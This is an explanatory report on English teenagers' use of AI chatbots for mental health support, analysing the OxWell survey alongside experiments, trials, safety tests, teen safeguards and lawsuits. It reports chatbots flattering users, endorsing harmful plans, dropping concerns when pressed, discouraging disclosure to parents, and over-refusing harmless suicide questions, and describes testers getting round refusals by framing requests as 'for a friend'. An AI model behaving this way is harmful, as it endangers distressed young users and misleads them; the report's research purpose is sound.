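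A rough calculation of what this could mean for the 55.9% assumes that students' opinions follow a bell curve and that the chatbots they used were as agreeable as the one in the experiment. On those assumptions, about 35% would have called a neutral chatbot helpful if they judged helpfulness purely by emotional support, and about 53% if they judged it purely by the information they got. OxWell didn't ask students what they wanted from AI, so there is no way to tell which estimate is nearer the truth.

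Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week experiment with 1,364 people. Participants who used the sycophantic chatbot consistently found their conversations more helpful, and felt better afterwards, than those who used the neutral one. But they did not feel better understood by other people, and they were slightly less satisfied with their real social lives (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70). When another 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without being told which was which, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one.

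Friendliness doesn't seem to have the same effect as agreement. Kirk and colleagues varied how warm and personal their chatbot was, and people found the warmer versions more engaging but no more helpful. Users can apparently separate a chatbot's friendliness from its usefulness, but find it harder to discount its agreement with them.

None of these experiments focused on distressed teenagers, for whom agreement might do more harm or more good. A student whose family dismisses their anxiety may benefit from hearing that it makes sense, and a good counsellor might begin the same way. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of what users write about ChatGPT, found that some valued its affirmation during difficult times. Others described people who drifted away from friends because ChatGPT kept telling them that the friends were the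 problem. Those people might well have called the chatbot helpful at the time.

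## Did AI replace other help, and why did most users want more?

Five in six of the students who used AI for mental health support also got help that year from friends, family, school or a service, so AI had not replaced all of their other help. It may have replaced or delayed some of it, but OxWell has no data on that. Nearly two thirds of the students who used AI this way wanted more support than they had. This may have little to do with AI, because many students who have never used a chatbot also want more support.

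### How the researchers sorted the users

Okechukwu and colleagues put each of the 662 users into one group, according to the most formal help the student had ticked besides AI.

| Most formal help besides AI | Students | Share of users |
|---|---|---|
| Health services or social care | 305 | 46.1% |
| School, community, family or friends | 248 | 37.5% |
| Other online sources | 57 | 8.6% |
| None | 52 | 7.9% |

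The last two rows add up to 109 students, or 16.5%, who had turned only to online sources.

Each group is broad. Formal help includes GPs, A&E, the NHS 111 phone line, social workers, private counsellors and CAMHS, so a single ten-minute appointment counts the same as a year of weekly therapy. A classmate could have been the only other support for a student in the second row. Fazel and Patel found that 30% of OxWell students would have liked support to help a friend with mental health difficulties. They suggest that the most distressed teenagers may be the most likely to turn to friends, who may not know what to do. OxWell also classes helplines as digital support, so some of the 57 students in the third row may have spoken to a trained person.

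### Is 92% a high figure?

Okechukwu and colleagues conclude that chatbots supplement other help rather than replace it, because 92.1% of users had some other support. But most OxWell students who get support use more than one source. In the 2023 wave, 27.0% of students had received support, and 56.7% of those had received more than one type. White and colleagues drew the combinations as a network, with lines joining sources that the same students had used. The network was denser for students who had been to CAMHS than for those helped by their parents, which suggests that teenagers collect more kinds of support as they move towards specialist care.

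The 56.7% can't be compared directly with the 92.1%, because the first is a share of all supported students and the second is a share of one source's users. Students with several sources count among the users of each one. Suppose that 43 of 100 supported students have one source each and the other 57 have three each. That makes 214 uses of a source, of which 171 (80%) are by students with more than one source. The typical source would then share 80% of its users with other sources, even though only 57% of students had more than one.

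The wording of the 2025 survey probably raised the overlap further. Fazel and Patel's percentages for all the sources add up to 266%, so the average student ticked between two and three, including those who ticked none. When students tick that many, most users of almost any source will have ticked another. The paper doesn't give the same figure for users of other sources, such as social media, which would make the 92.1% easier to interpret.

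Careless answers could also inflate the overlap, because a student who ticked every box as a joke would count as having had formal help. At the joke rate in the 2023 data, 127 of the 662 users would have done this. If they had, only 33% of the genuine users would have had formal help, and nearly 10% would have used AI alone.

### The case for calling AI a supplement

The 46.1% with formal help is better evidence for the paper's interpretation than the 92.1%. Among all OxWell students, 9% had received mental health support from a GP, 6% from CAMHS and 5% from a private counsellor, and many of these must be the same students. Chatbot users were therefore almost certainly more likely than their classmates to have seen a professional. If chatbots were drawing teenagers away from services, we might expect users to be less likely to have seen one.

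American surveys also found that people who had sought professional help were more likely to use AI for their mental health. McBain and colleagues found that 27.7% of young people who had recently spoken to a physician about their mental health had asked a chatbot for advice, which implies about 17% among everyone else. Ueda, Birnbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, surveyed 1,805 US adults aged 18 to 49. The odds of using AI for mental health every week were about twice as high for people in counselling as for people who had never had it.

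But distress could produce this pattern even if chatbots were replacing care. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 teenagers have a mental health condition. Of those 100, 50 are in treatment and 50 are on a waiting list, and chatbots are used for support by 20% of the first group and 30% of the second. Among the 900 teenagers without a condition, 5% use one. In this example, going without care makes an unwell teenager more likely to use a chatbot. Yet a survey that compared everyone in treatment with everyone else would find rates of 20% and 6%, and chatbot users would look better connected to services than other teenagers.

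This may explain an apparent conflict with the Youth Endowment Fund, which said, according to NTD, that online resources are "disproportionately accessed by those who are not receiving in-person professional help". OxWell and the American surveys seem to show the reverse for AI. Both could be right if the fund's statement holds among teenagers with similar needs. The OxWell team could test this by comparing chatbot use between students with and without formal help who have similar symptom scores. The fund's statement also covers every kind of online resource, and AI might differ from the rest.

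### What could have happened within the year

The 305 students with formal help would include those who used AI as a stopgap, a supplement, a replacement or a route to care. A girl might talk to ChatGPT while she waits for CAMHS after a GP referral. A boy might use it between sessions with his counsellor, or stop seeing the counsellor because ChatGPT is easier to talk to. Another girl might ask it whether her panic attacks are serious enough to mention, and then book an appointment.

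OxWell can't show whether AI replaced other help, because students reported which sources they had used over the year but not the order. White and colleagues stress the same limitation in their networks from 2023. Delays in seeking other help are just as hard to detect. If ChatGPT reassured a student for three months before she told her mother, she would tick both AI and parents.

Whether AI replaced something also depends on what the student would have done without it. A boy who messages ChatGPT at midnight might otherwise have woken his father, called a helpline or tried to sleep. Only the first two would mean that AI replaced other help. Even for the 52 students who used AI alone, it replaced other help only if they would otherwise have told someone.

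### Do people see professionals less after they start using AI?

In Ueda and colleagues' study, 511 adults used AI for their mental health at least weekly and had seen a mental health professional at some point. The researchers asked them whether they had seen professionals less often, about as often or more often since they began using AI.

| Group | Number | Less often | About the same | More often |
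|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 511 | 28.4% | 57.3% | 14.3% |
| Currently in counselling | 172 | 15.7% | 58.7% | 25.6% |
| In counselling only in the past | 339 | 34.8% | 56.6% | 8.6% |
| Heavy AI users | 83 | 50.6% | 37.3% | 12.0% |

Twice as many people reported fewer visits as reported more. This is a reason to doubt that AI only adds to other help, but it is weak evidence that AI caused the drop. Of the 145 people who went less often, 118 were no longer in counselling at all, and people stop therapy for many reasons, such as recovering, losing their insurance or moving house. The question was about what had changed since they started using AI, so someone who finished treatment as planned could truthfully answer "less".

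The difference between current and past clients is hard to interpret for a similar reason. The past group includes everyone who gave up counselling, and the current group includes everyone who recently started it.

The result for heavy users is more worrying. Heavy users turned to AI for their mental health every day, for at least half an hour on five or six days a week, or for at least an hour on three or four days. They had 2.4 times the odds of having had suicidal thoughts in the past year, so they may have the most to lose from fewer visits. They also rated AI about as highly as human professionals for seeking help with a mental health concern, while other groups clearly preferred the professionals. But fewer visits could be the cause of heavy use rather than the result, since someone whose therapy has just ended may use a chatbot more.

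If AI replaces other help mainly among heavy users, that would be hard to detect in OxWell, because the survey counts any use, however light. In Ueda and colleagues' sample, heavy users made up only 16% of the people who used AI for their mental health each week.

These were American adults from an online panel, recalling their behaviour, and many would have had to pay for a therapist. English teenagers can get free care from the NHS, but they often depend on a parent or teacher to arrange it. Ueda and colleagues say that researchers need to follow people over time to find out whether AI draws them away from counselling.

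Experiments are better for separating cause from effect. In the one closest to this question, Ibrahim and colleagues found that a sycophantic chatbot left people slightly less satisfied with their social lives. That makes it more plausible that a chatbot could reduce the appeal of human help, but it doesn't show that a distressed teenager would stop seeing a counsellor.

### The students who used AI alone

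The 52 students with no other support were 0.2% of the sample, or about two in a school of 1,000. Adding those who had used only AI and other online sources raises the number to four or five.

Okechukwu and colleagues call these online-only students a clinically relevant group who may be less visible to services and harder to support. They are right about visibility, because adults may not know that these students wanted help. But it is unclear how unwell the students were. The researchers didn't model who was in the AI-only group because it was so small. It could include both severely depressed students who trust nobody and students who asked ChatGPT about exam nerves once and felt fine the next day.

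Far more distressed students had no support than used AI alone. In the 2023 wave, 9,094 students had raised depression and anxiety scores, and about 5,200 of them had received no support from any of the 18 sources listed. Some would have ticked a parent or friend under the broader 2025 wording, but the number would still have to fall by 99% to match the 52 who used AI alone. A school looking for hidden distress would probably find much more of it among students who had asked neither a person nor a chatbot for help.

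### Most American users told nobody

A teenager's counsellor may not know that the teenager also uses a chatbot. McBain and colleagues found that 63.3% of young Americans who had asked AI for mental health advice had told nobody about it. Only 28.0% of users had told a friend, and 16.4% had told a trusted adult, such as a parent, teacher or physician.

Users who had recently talked to a doctor about their mental health were no more likely to have told anyone about the chatbot (odds ratio 1.01, interval 0.43 to 2.35). The interval is wide enough that there could be a large difference in either direction, but the result gives no reason to assume that patients who discuss their mental health with a doctor also mention the chatbot. A doctor who doesn't know about the chatbot may have no chance to correct advice that conflicts with their own.

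The question behind the 63.3% was about disclosing the use of AI, so these young people may still have told someone about their problems. A teenager can tell her mother all about a break-up without mentioning that she also asked ChatGPT. Many people wouldn't think to mention a Google search either. McBain and colleagues knew of no comparable figures for how many young people tell their parents about mental health care from a person, so it is hard to judge how secretive chatbot users are.

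OxWell's results suggest that most English users had confided in someone about something, but the survey didn't report whether they had told anyone about using AI.

### Which users wanted more support?

Of the users, 63.2% wanted additional support. To see which users were more likely to want it, the researchers used the same ten characteristics as in their model of who used AI.

| Characteristic | Adjusted odds ratio for wanting more | 95% confidence interval |
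|---|---|---|
| Often went to bed hungry | 3.25 | 1.06–12.28 |
| Sometimes went to bed hungry | 2.60 | 1.31–5.51 |
| Had ever self-harmed | 2.12 | 1.28–3.57 |
| Often lonely | 2.06 | 1.13–3.77 |
| Bullied once, twice or a few times recently | 1.81 | 1.11–2.99 |
| Asian or Asian British | 1.80 | 1.09–2.99 |
| Depression and anxiety symptoms, per standard deviation | 1.30 | 1.05–1.64 |

If half of the users who had never self-harmed wanted more, the odds ratio of 2.12 means about 68% of similar users who had self-harmed would want more.

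The model covers only 601 students, and none of its seven significant results would remain significant after the strictest correction for its 20 or so comparisons. Any one of them could be due to chance. But chance alone would be expected to produce only about one significant result, and most of the seven fit the explanation that the students with the most difficulties wanted the most help.

Hunger has the highest odds ratios, although the interval for students who were often hungry is so wide that the true figure could be close to 1. The model adjusted for symptoms and loneliness, so distress alone shouldn't explain the link. Poorer families may have less support to give. White and colleagues point out that money problems can keep parents away from home for longer, and parents are the source of support students use most.

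Asian students were more likely than White students to use AI, to find it helpful, and to want more support. This is further evidence that barriers to other help explain some of the ethnic difference in AI use. A simpler explanation is that Asian students who use AI have more needs that the statistical model doesn't measure.

### Did AI leave a need unmet?

Okechukwu and colleagues suggest that chatbots may be "filling a gap without closing it". This is right only if users lacked something that AI partly provided. But a boy could have said he wanted more help because CAMHS had discharged him too soon, or because he wished his parents would listen.

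The researchers also describe chatbots as often helpful but not sufficient. Many students may have felt that way, but the published figures don't show how many. Anywhere from 72 to all 324 of the students who found AI helpful could have wanted more support. If it was only 72, most of the students who wanted more support hadn't found AI helpful. A table combining the two answers would show the actual number.

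A bigger gap is that the paper doesn't report how many students who had never used AI wanted more support. OxWell asked all students the same question, and Fazel and Patel's chart of the answers suggests that the difference might be small. No more than 42% of students chose any one answer on the chart. If "no" is one of the charted answers, at least 58% of all students would count as wanting more under the paper's definition, compared with 63.2% of chatbot users.

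Many students in an earlier OxWell survey felt they needed more help before ChatGPT existed. *Access to and perceived unmet need for mental health services and support* (Soneson, White and colleagues, 2024) analysed answers from students in Years 12 and 13 in the summer of 2020. Of the 1,377 who had never had mental health support and answered the question, 34.1% felt they could have benefited from mental health services. Among those with symptoms above the clinical threshold, the figure was 72.0% (77 of 107 students).

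The 2020 figure isn't directly comparable with the 63.2%, because the 2020 question went only to students who had never had support, had no time limit, and asked about "services", which students may have taken to exclude parents and friends. Many schools were also partly closed because of Covid-19. Still, it shows that a high level of perceived unmet need among distressed teenagers is not evidence that a chatbot has failed them.

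In a survey of 2,310 Australian teenagers, which Soneson and colleagues cite, about a third said they had needed support. Of those, around half had their needs fully met, and a quarter had received some support but not enough. So roughly one in three of the teenagers who needed and received support found it insufficient. That is about half the OxWell figure, but it is easier to say you would have liked more support than to say your needs were not met.

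The most useful comparison group would be OxWell students who had similar symptoms and similar help from other people but did not use AI. If 63% of them wanted more too, there would be no sign that AI had made a difference. If only 45% did, AI might have left its users less satisfied, or students already dissatisfied with their other help might have been more likely to try AI.

### What help could English teenagers get?

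Students in England who want professional help can often see a counsellor, nurse or pastoral worker at school, or they can see a GP, who may refer them to child and adolescent mental health services (CAMHS). School support varies widely, even within the same region. Fazel and Patel found that students often turn to form tutors and other teachers because they already know and trust them.

Many teenagers who need help don't get it from services. Soneson and colleagues cite research showing that only a quarter to a half of children and adolescents with a diagnosable disorder reach mental health services. In the Youth Endowment Fund's survey of 13- to 17-year-olds in England and Wales, 53% of those with a diagnosed condition were receiving no support. The fund's figures on their situation imply the following breakdown.

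| Situation of teenagers with a diagnosed condition | Share |
|---|---|
| Receiving support | 47% |
| On a waiting list | 27% |
| Neither receiving support nor waiting for it | 19% |
| Referred for treatment, but the referral was declined | 7% |

A quarter of all the teenagers had a diagnosis, so about 7% of 13- to 17-year-olds had a diagnosis and were waiting for help, more than twice the share of OxWell students who had used AI for mental health support. Long waits could therefore easily explain why many users wanted more.

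The 53% probably overstates how many were missing out on mental health care. The fund's list of conditions went beyond mental health, so a 16-year-old who had speech therapy at primary school and no longer needs it could count as having a diagnosis but no support. The figures also come from teenagers' own answers, not from health records.

Some teenagers never ask for help, and waiting lists wouldn't explain why. Among the small minority who had a diagnosed or suspected condition and hadn't told anyone they trusted, the most common reason was that they didn't think the problem was serious enough. Others may worry about privacy. Fazel and Patel report that students who had self-harmed were especially unsure whether services would tell their parents. A chatbot has no waiting list or severity threshold, which could make it attractive to both groups.

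OxWell's data could help show which problem matters most, because students who wanted more support selected the kind they wanted. If most chatbot users selected health services, long waits would be a likely reason. If most selected family or friends, shorter CAMHS waits would do little for them.

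## What is known about the benefits and dangers of chatbot support for teenagers?

The OxWell survey did not measure whether students' symptoms changed after they used a chatbot, or whether any of them came to harm. Trials suggest that chatbots built for mental health may ease mild depression and anxiety in young people, but hardly any trials have tested general-purpose chatbots. In safety tests, general-purpose chatbots usually respond well when a simulated teenager openly mentions suicide, but less reliably when the teenager only hints at it.

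### Trials in young people

Orygen, an Australian youth mental health organisation, reviews controlled trials in people aged 12 to 25 in *How effective is artificial intelligence (AI) in youth mental health interventions?* (2026), which it updates as research appears. It found 12 trials published by the end of April 2026, which tested 13 chatbots with 2,620 young people. The participants had elevated symptoms of depression, anxiety or loneliness, and they used the chatbots without other support for one to 12 weeks. Only two of the 13 chatbots were general-purpose.

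The results depend on what the chatbots were up against.

| Comparison group | Effect of chatbots on depression and anxiety |
|---|---|
| No treatment, or a waiting list | Symptoms appeared to improve more with a chatbot |
| Attention control (an activity that takes similar time but contains no therapy) | Unclear |
| Another treatment, such as cognitive behavioural therapy from a person | Similar improvement, in four studies of depression and two of anxiety |

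Students given a chatbot may feel better partly because they expect to, whereas students on a waiting list know they are getting nothing. The trials show no clear benefit over an attention control, which gives the comparison group some other activity or contact and so removes much of this difference in expectations. Orygen rates the evidence as low certainty, so new studies could change the conclusion, and it can't tell whether the improvements were large enough to matter to young people.

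The largest trial in the review is also the most encouraging. Shoshani (2026), in *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, tested a chatbot called Kai with university students in psychological distress. According to The Washington Times (2026), the Israeli study divided 995 students between Kai, face-to-face group therapy and a waiting list, and ran from April to October 2025. ConsultantLive's *Conversational AI for Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes, With Anat Shoshani, PhD* reports that after 12 weeks, anxiety scores had improved by 2.15 points more with Kai than on the waiting list (95% confidence interval 1.65 to 2.65), and by 2.17 points more than in group therapy (1.67 to 2.67).

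Those two differences are almost identical, so group therapy did no better for anxiety than waiting. Kai's advantage over group therapy is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot can match good human therapy. Kai still did better than the waiting list, but the difference is modest if the trial used the GAD-7, the most common anxiety scale in this research, which runs from 0 to 21. The Washington Times also reports that the groups did not differ on symptoms of post-traumatic stress.

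Evidence for school-age children is thinner. In *Generative AI in Youth Mental Health Apps*, Høgsdal, Kyrrestad and Kaiser (2026) found five studies of apps that use generative AI with people aged 11 to 24. The study with participants closest in age to OxWell's followed 116 American students aged 10 to 18 who used a school app called Alongside. It had no comparison group, so nobody can separate any effect of the app from ordinary changes in how students feel over time.

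Most of these studies also did little to measure harm. Seven of the 12 trials in Orygen's review did not measure or report harmful events, and three recorded none. In the other two, some participants had suicidal thoughts, became more distressed or went to an emergency department, but this happened about as often among participants without the chatbot. None of the 12 research teams formally checked whether the chatbots' replies were safe. Høgsdal and colleagues found no systematic measurement of harm in the five studies they reviewed, and they warn that the absence of reported harm may only mean that researchers did not look for it.

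### Why the results don't carry over to ChatGPT or Gemini

Seven of Orygen's 13 chatbots selected from replies that clinicians or researchers had written. Five were hybrids that used AI to phrase approved therapeutic content. Only one generated its replies freely, as ChatGPT and Gemini do, and its effect on symptoms was unclear. A scripted chatbot may respond clumsily to something unexpected, but its makers can check everything it might say to a teenager, which OpenAI and Google can't do with their chatbots.

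Some of the chatbots also had human support. According to the university's news release on EurekAlert!, Kai has a support team on call around the clock, and the system alerts the team when a user seems to be at risk. The trial therefore tested a chatbot backed by human staff, which a student who confides in ChatGPT does not have.

Many of the trials excluded young people who had a diagnosis, had severe symptoms or were in treatment. Those criteria would have ruled out a good number of OxWell's chatbot users, since so many had formal help.

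ChatGPT may still be at least as helpful as the chatbots in the trials. It is much better at conversation than a scripted chatbot. The 11 young advisers Orygen consulted said they would be most likely to turn to ChatGPT, and unlikely to use a mental health app unless a professional suggested one. They valued being able to "offload" without burdening friends or family, but their experiences can't show whether symptoms improved.

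A direct test of general chatbots is feasible. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, randomly assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, to ChatGPT or to a group that only completed assessments. The pilot was small, and adults recruited online are a poor substitute for Year 9 students. A larger trial of the same design with teenagers would be far more informative about OxWell's users than another trial of a scripted app. Until then, the closest evidence may be Kirk and colleagues' month-long experiment, which found no discernible benefit in ordinary adults.

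### How do chatbots respond to a teenager in crisis?

Safety researchers don't have to wait for symptoms to change. They pose as teenagers, describe a problem and have experts judge the replies.

Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues (2025), in *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns*, tested 25 of the most visited chatbots (10 general-purpose and 15 companion). One researcher held three conversations with each, playing a teenager who had suicidal thoughts, had been sexually assaulted or was using drugs. Two paediatricians then rated the 75 transcripts without knowing which chatbot had produced them.

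| Paediatricians' rating | General-purpose chatbots (30 conversations) | Companion chatbots (45 conversations) |
|---|---|---|
| Clinically appropriate | 83.3% | 22.2% |
| Empathetic | 93.3% | 42.2% |
| Recognised the need for professional care | 90.0% | 40.0% |
| Gave a referral to a specific service or resource | 73.3% | 11.1% |

The press coverage mostly missed the large difference between companion and general-purpose chatbots. Scimex's *Popular chatbots aren't ready to support teens in crisis* opens by calling chatbots "terrible" at supporting adolescents in crisis. This is a fair description of the companion chatbots, which did badly even on empathy, the quality their makers advertise, but not of the general-purpose chatbots that OxWell asked about. Their results were still not reassuring, since in eight of 30 conversations about an emergency they did not direct the teenager to any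 specific source of help.

A teenager doesn't always present a chatbot with an obvious emergency. In *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, Clark (2025) asked 10 bots to approve two bad ideas from each of three fictional teenagers. All 10 opposed a boy's plan to try cocaine. But nine supported a depressed girl's wish to stay in her bedroom for a month without speaking to another person, four supported a boy with mania who wanted to leave school, and three supported a 14-year-old's date with a teacher. Three bots also encouraged the girl's wish to join her AI friends "in eternity", apparently without recognising it as a reference to suicide.

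The companion bot Nomi endorsed five of the six ideas. Replika, the therapy app Earkick and a "psychologist" on Character.AI endorsed three each, while ChatGPT and Gemini endorsed one each. (Clark gives the total as 19 out of 60, but the results for individual bots and for individual ideas both add up to 20.) All but one of the bots in the study endorsed the month in the bedroom, so at least one of ChatGPT and Gemini, and probably both, must have endorsed that idea.

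This was a small pilot in which Clark selected the bots, played the teenagers and scored the replies. Clark also praised the bots for being helpful and pressed them for a clear answer, which may have made them more likely to agree. Real teenagers also praise and press chatbots, though, and several bots that first raised concerns dropped them when pressed. The result fits the wider evidence on sycophancy.

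### Hints and long conversations

The conversations in Clark's study lasted 15 to 30 minutes. Many other tests use a single message and reply, which suits chatbots well. For *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford Medicine tested chatbots in both short and extended conversations, covering conditions from anxiety to psychosis. The testing took four months, according to *Teens Should Steer Clear of Using AI Chatbots for Mental Health* (Klein, 2025).

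Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) covers ChatGPT with GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Meta AI with Llama 4. The testers used teenage accounts for all except Claude, which Anthropic restricts to adults. They found that the chatbots usually replied appropriately to explicit statements about suicide or self-harm, and that these replies had improved significantly. Over longer conversations, the chatbots missed signs of psychosis, mania and eating disorders that appeared gradually. They often offered a physical explanation or general lifestyle advice when the teenager needed urgent care.

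Common Sense Media rated the risk "unacceptable" and advised teenagers not to use chatbots for any emotional support. Its tests support the warning about serious illness better than the blanket advice. The testers did not follow real teenagers or compare using a chatbot with what teenagers would otherwise have done, which might be nothing. The assessment also describes mental health support as one of the most common ways teenagers use AI, but the figure behind that claim is for companionship, a much broader category.

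Chatbots' weakness with indirect disclosures is better established because other researchers have also found it. Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues (2026) reviewed the research in *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* and concluded that chatbots do best when the risk is plainly low or plainly high. In one study they describe, chatbots responded inappropriately at least 20% of the time to messages that implied suicidal thoughts without stating them. In another, unsafe content increased as conversations went on. OpenAI has acknowledged a similar problem with its safeguards in long conversations, according to Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT for Teens tackles risky chats and homework shortcuts*.

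Users can also get around a refusal. Zuromski and colleagues describe a test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, in which researchers posing as a 13-year-old struggling with self-harm got harmful content 44% of the time. When the chatbot refused, they often got an answer by saying the question was for a friend or a presentation.

Chatbots can fail through too much caution as well. Some have refused to answer harmless factual questions about suicide, and one study found evidence-based prevention advice in only 4% of replies to questions on the subject. Most tests count a helpline number as a success, yet in a study of adults who had used chatbots during a crisis, nobody reported calling the line the chatbot suggested, and some found the suggestion distressing. Zuromski and colleagues know of no research on whether teenagers follow these referrals. (All four work for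 Crisis Text Line, an American service that connects people in crisis with human counsellors, so their employer has an interest in the answer.)

All of these tests rely on adults' ideas of how teenagers write. Nobody has yet studied real conversations between chatbots and suicidal teenagers, so the failure rates can't be used to estimate how likely a particular teenager is to get a bad reply.

### What have companies added for minors?

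Chatbots' advice about suicide was improving before students took the OxWell survey. *An Examination of Generative AI Response to Suicide Inquires* (Campbell, Babb and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers several chatbots gave in 2023 and 2024 when asked how to help a suicidal friend. The 2024 answers were fuller and more accurate.

Most safeguards made specifically for teenagers came later. OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025. A parent who links their account to their child's can block use at certain hours, turn off features such as memory, and receive alerts in what OpenAI calls "limited high-risk situations". Teenagers can unlink their accounts, but ChatGPT then notifies the parent, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Now Has Safety Features For Teens*.

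In January 2026, OpenAI said it would start automatically placing users in an under-18 version of ChatGPT if its software estimated that they were minors. The software bases its estimate on signals such as when people use ChatGPT, what they talk about and the age they give. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026) reports that on 18 August 2026 the company began launching ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections for ages 13 to 17, worldwide. The protections include a filter for sensitive content that teenagers can't switch off, reminders to take breaks and parental alerts about eating disorders. OpenAI's rules also forbid the chatbot to use romantic language with minors, encourage emotional dependence or suggest that it has feelings.

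The fullest independent check is Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026). The testers ran a set of prompts on teenage accounts in July and early August, then repeated it after the launch. They tested more than 4,000 prompts in total.

| Safeguard | Result in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| Crisis referral | ChatGPT missed more than one in four of the referrals that testers thought necessary |
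| Parental alerts | None from more than a dozen new linked accounts, despite explicit messages about suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating |
| Age prediction | Accounts registered to adults stayed in the adult version for days, even after testers said they were 13 |
| Limits on acting like a friend | ChatGPT still talked like a friend to teenagers who treated it as a person |
| Refusal of explicit sexual role-play | Worked |

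Testers did get alerts from accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. Common Sense Media infers that the alerts depend more on a user's history than on how serious a message is. Such a design could spare parents many false alarms, but it would not alert the parents of a teenager who discloses suicidal thoughts in a first conversation.

Tech Times' *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports two alerts in 450 prompts, which would be a failure rate of over 99% only if every prompt had warranted an alert. OpenAI never promised an alert for each worrying message. The lack of alerts from the new accounts is stronger evidence of a problem.

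OpenAI disputes the findings and argues that the tests did not reflect how its safeguards work, according to Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Media Rates ChatGPT for Teens an "Unacceptable Risk"* (2026). Test accounts may look different from real teenagers' accounts, particularly to software that relies on patterns of use. But a parent who has just linked a child's account would reasonably expect the alerts to work that week.

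Common Sense Media also says that some protections got worse with the launch. Repeating the same prompts on the same kinds of accounts is a good way to check this, although OpenAI could have changed other parts of ChatGPT in the same weeks. The result on referrals looks close to what Brewster and colleagues found in 2025, when general-purpose chatbots gave no referral in 27% of conversations. The two tests used different scenarios and standards, so the similarity doesn't show that nothing improved in between.

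Using a simulated teenager's account, Zhu also found gaps in OpenAI's parental controls, including delayed enforcement and weak age checks (*Testing OpenAI Parental Controls*). Nix reports research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but often failed to refer users to help (*AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, 2026).

ChatGPT has had far more of this scrutiny than its competitors. Google and Meta also offer accounts for teenagers, but the detailed results for Gemini and Meta AI come from the 2025 assessment, which covered models that are now a year old.

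#### Does human backup help?

An app made for therapy isn't necessarily safer than ChatGPT. Common Sense Media's *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* (May 2026) reported on more than 3,100 exchanges with five therapy apps. Wysa, one of the most popular, failed to recognise psychiatric emergencies and had no human oversight. Earkick and Youper disappeared from app stores during the testing, leaving more than three million users without support.

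The two school apps in the test, Alongside and Sonar, did better because they had staff supporting the software. When testers simulated a crisis, a trained person phoned the account's guardian within 15 minutes. This is good evidence that the system can reach an adult quickly, but the test couldn't show what happens to a real child after the call. Some teenagers might also stop confiding in the app because they fear that call.

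### Deaths and lawsuits

The worst reported harms are suicides. Zuromski and colleagues describe two American cases. In 2024, a 14-year-old boy died after months of conversations with a Character.AI companion chatbot, which discussed suicide with him at length without encouraging him to speak to his family or a professional. In 2025, a 16-year-old boy died after ChatGPT discouraged him from telling his parents about his suicidal thoughts.

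Both families sued. Character.AI's maker agreed in January 2026 to settle the first case. In the second, OpenAI denied in a November 2025 court filing that ChatGPT had caused the boy's death. Neither a settlement nor a complaint, which gives one side's account, establishes what caused a death. The chat records are still important evidence because they can show that a chatbot said something dangerous to a child, whatever else was happening in the child's life.

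By November 2025, Common Sense Media had counted at least four teenagers and two young adults whose deaths people had linked to conversations with AI about mental health. The count includes only deaths that became public, usually because a family found the conversations and spoke publicly. The number of suicidal teenagers who use chatbots is also unknown, so a death rate can't be calculated.

Even a complete count of deaths that followed chatbot conversations would not show whether chatbots raise the risk of suicide, because some deaths would follow such conversations even if chatbots made no difference to anyone's risk. Campbell and colleagues cite a national survey in which 20% of American high school students had seriously considered attempting suicide in the past year. RAND reports that 19.2% of young Americans had ever asked a chatbot for mental health advice. If the two were unrelated,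 about 3,800 of every 100,000 students would still fall into both groups. To find out whether chatbots raise the risk, researchers would have to compare similar teenagers who do and don't use them.

Cases where a chatbot helped are even harder to count, because they leave no court record. Zuromski and colleagues cite a study of adult students who used a companion chatbot, in which 3% said it had stopped them from attempting suicide. They may be right, but they can't know what they would have done without it. No study has followed young chatbot users over time to see whether their risk of suicide rises or falls.

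### Mild distress and serious illness

There is no good evidence that a general-purpose chatbot improves the mental health of a teenager who is stressed about exams or has fallen out with a friend, and little sign that a short conversation is dangerous. Orygen considers AI more suitable for reflecting, finding ideas and learning skills than for self-diagnosis or as a main source of support. But even an ordinary question can be a sign of a more serious problem. *How do Artificial Intelligence chatbots respond to questions from adolescent personas*, which tested two chatbots with fictional teenagers' questions about eating, weight and appearance, found that they typically gave friendly lists of advice and discouraged drastic action. However, the chatbots did not ask for any context before answering. A school nurse asked the same question about losing weight quickly would probably want to know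 why the student was asking.

The evidence is against relying on a chatbot to support a teenager with severe depression, an eating disorder, psychosis or suicidal thoughts. Only two of the trials in Orygen's review recruited patients, and they did not show a clear benefit even from tools made for mental health support. The safety tests found the most failures when users hinted at problems, expressed unusual beliefs or had long conversations, as these teenagers are likely to do. A chatbot may still be useful if it persuades a teenager who has told nobody to call a helpline or wake a parent, although it can't check whether they did.

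## What are schools, health services and lawmakers doing?

Okechukwu and colleagues advise clinicians, schools and policymakers to expect that teenagers who use AI for support may need extra help, and to include chatbots in wider discussions of where young people find support. The UK government has decided against a minimum age for general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT. It has promised compulsory breaks for under-18s and action on harmful mental health advice, but its deadline for bringing in the rules is July 2027.

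### The researchers' advice

Okechukwu and colleagues make three recommendations, which rest on different results.

| Recommendation | Findings behind it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Be aware that users are likely to be more vulnerable and may benefit from more support | Higher odds of use among students who were lonely, hungry or had more symptoms; 63.2% of users wanted more support | No figure for how many non-users wanted more |
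| Acknowledge and explore chatbots in wider conversations about support | 55.9% of those who rated AI found it helpful; 92.1% of users had other support | Ratings don't show whether anyone's health improved |
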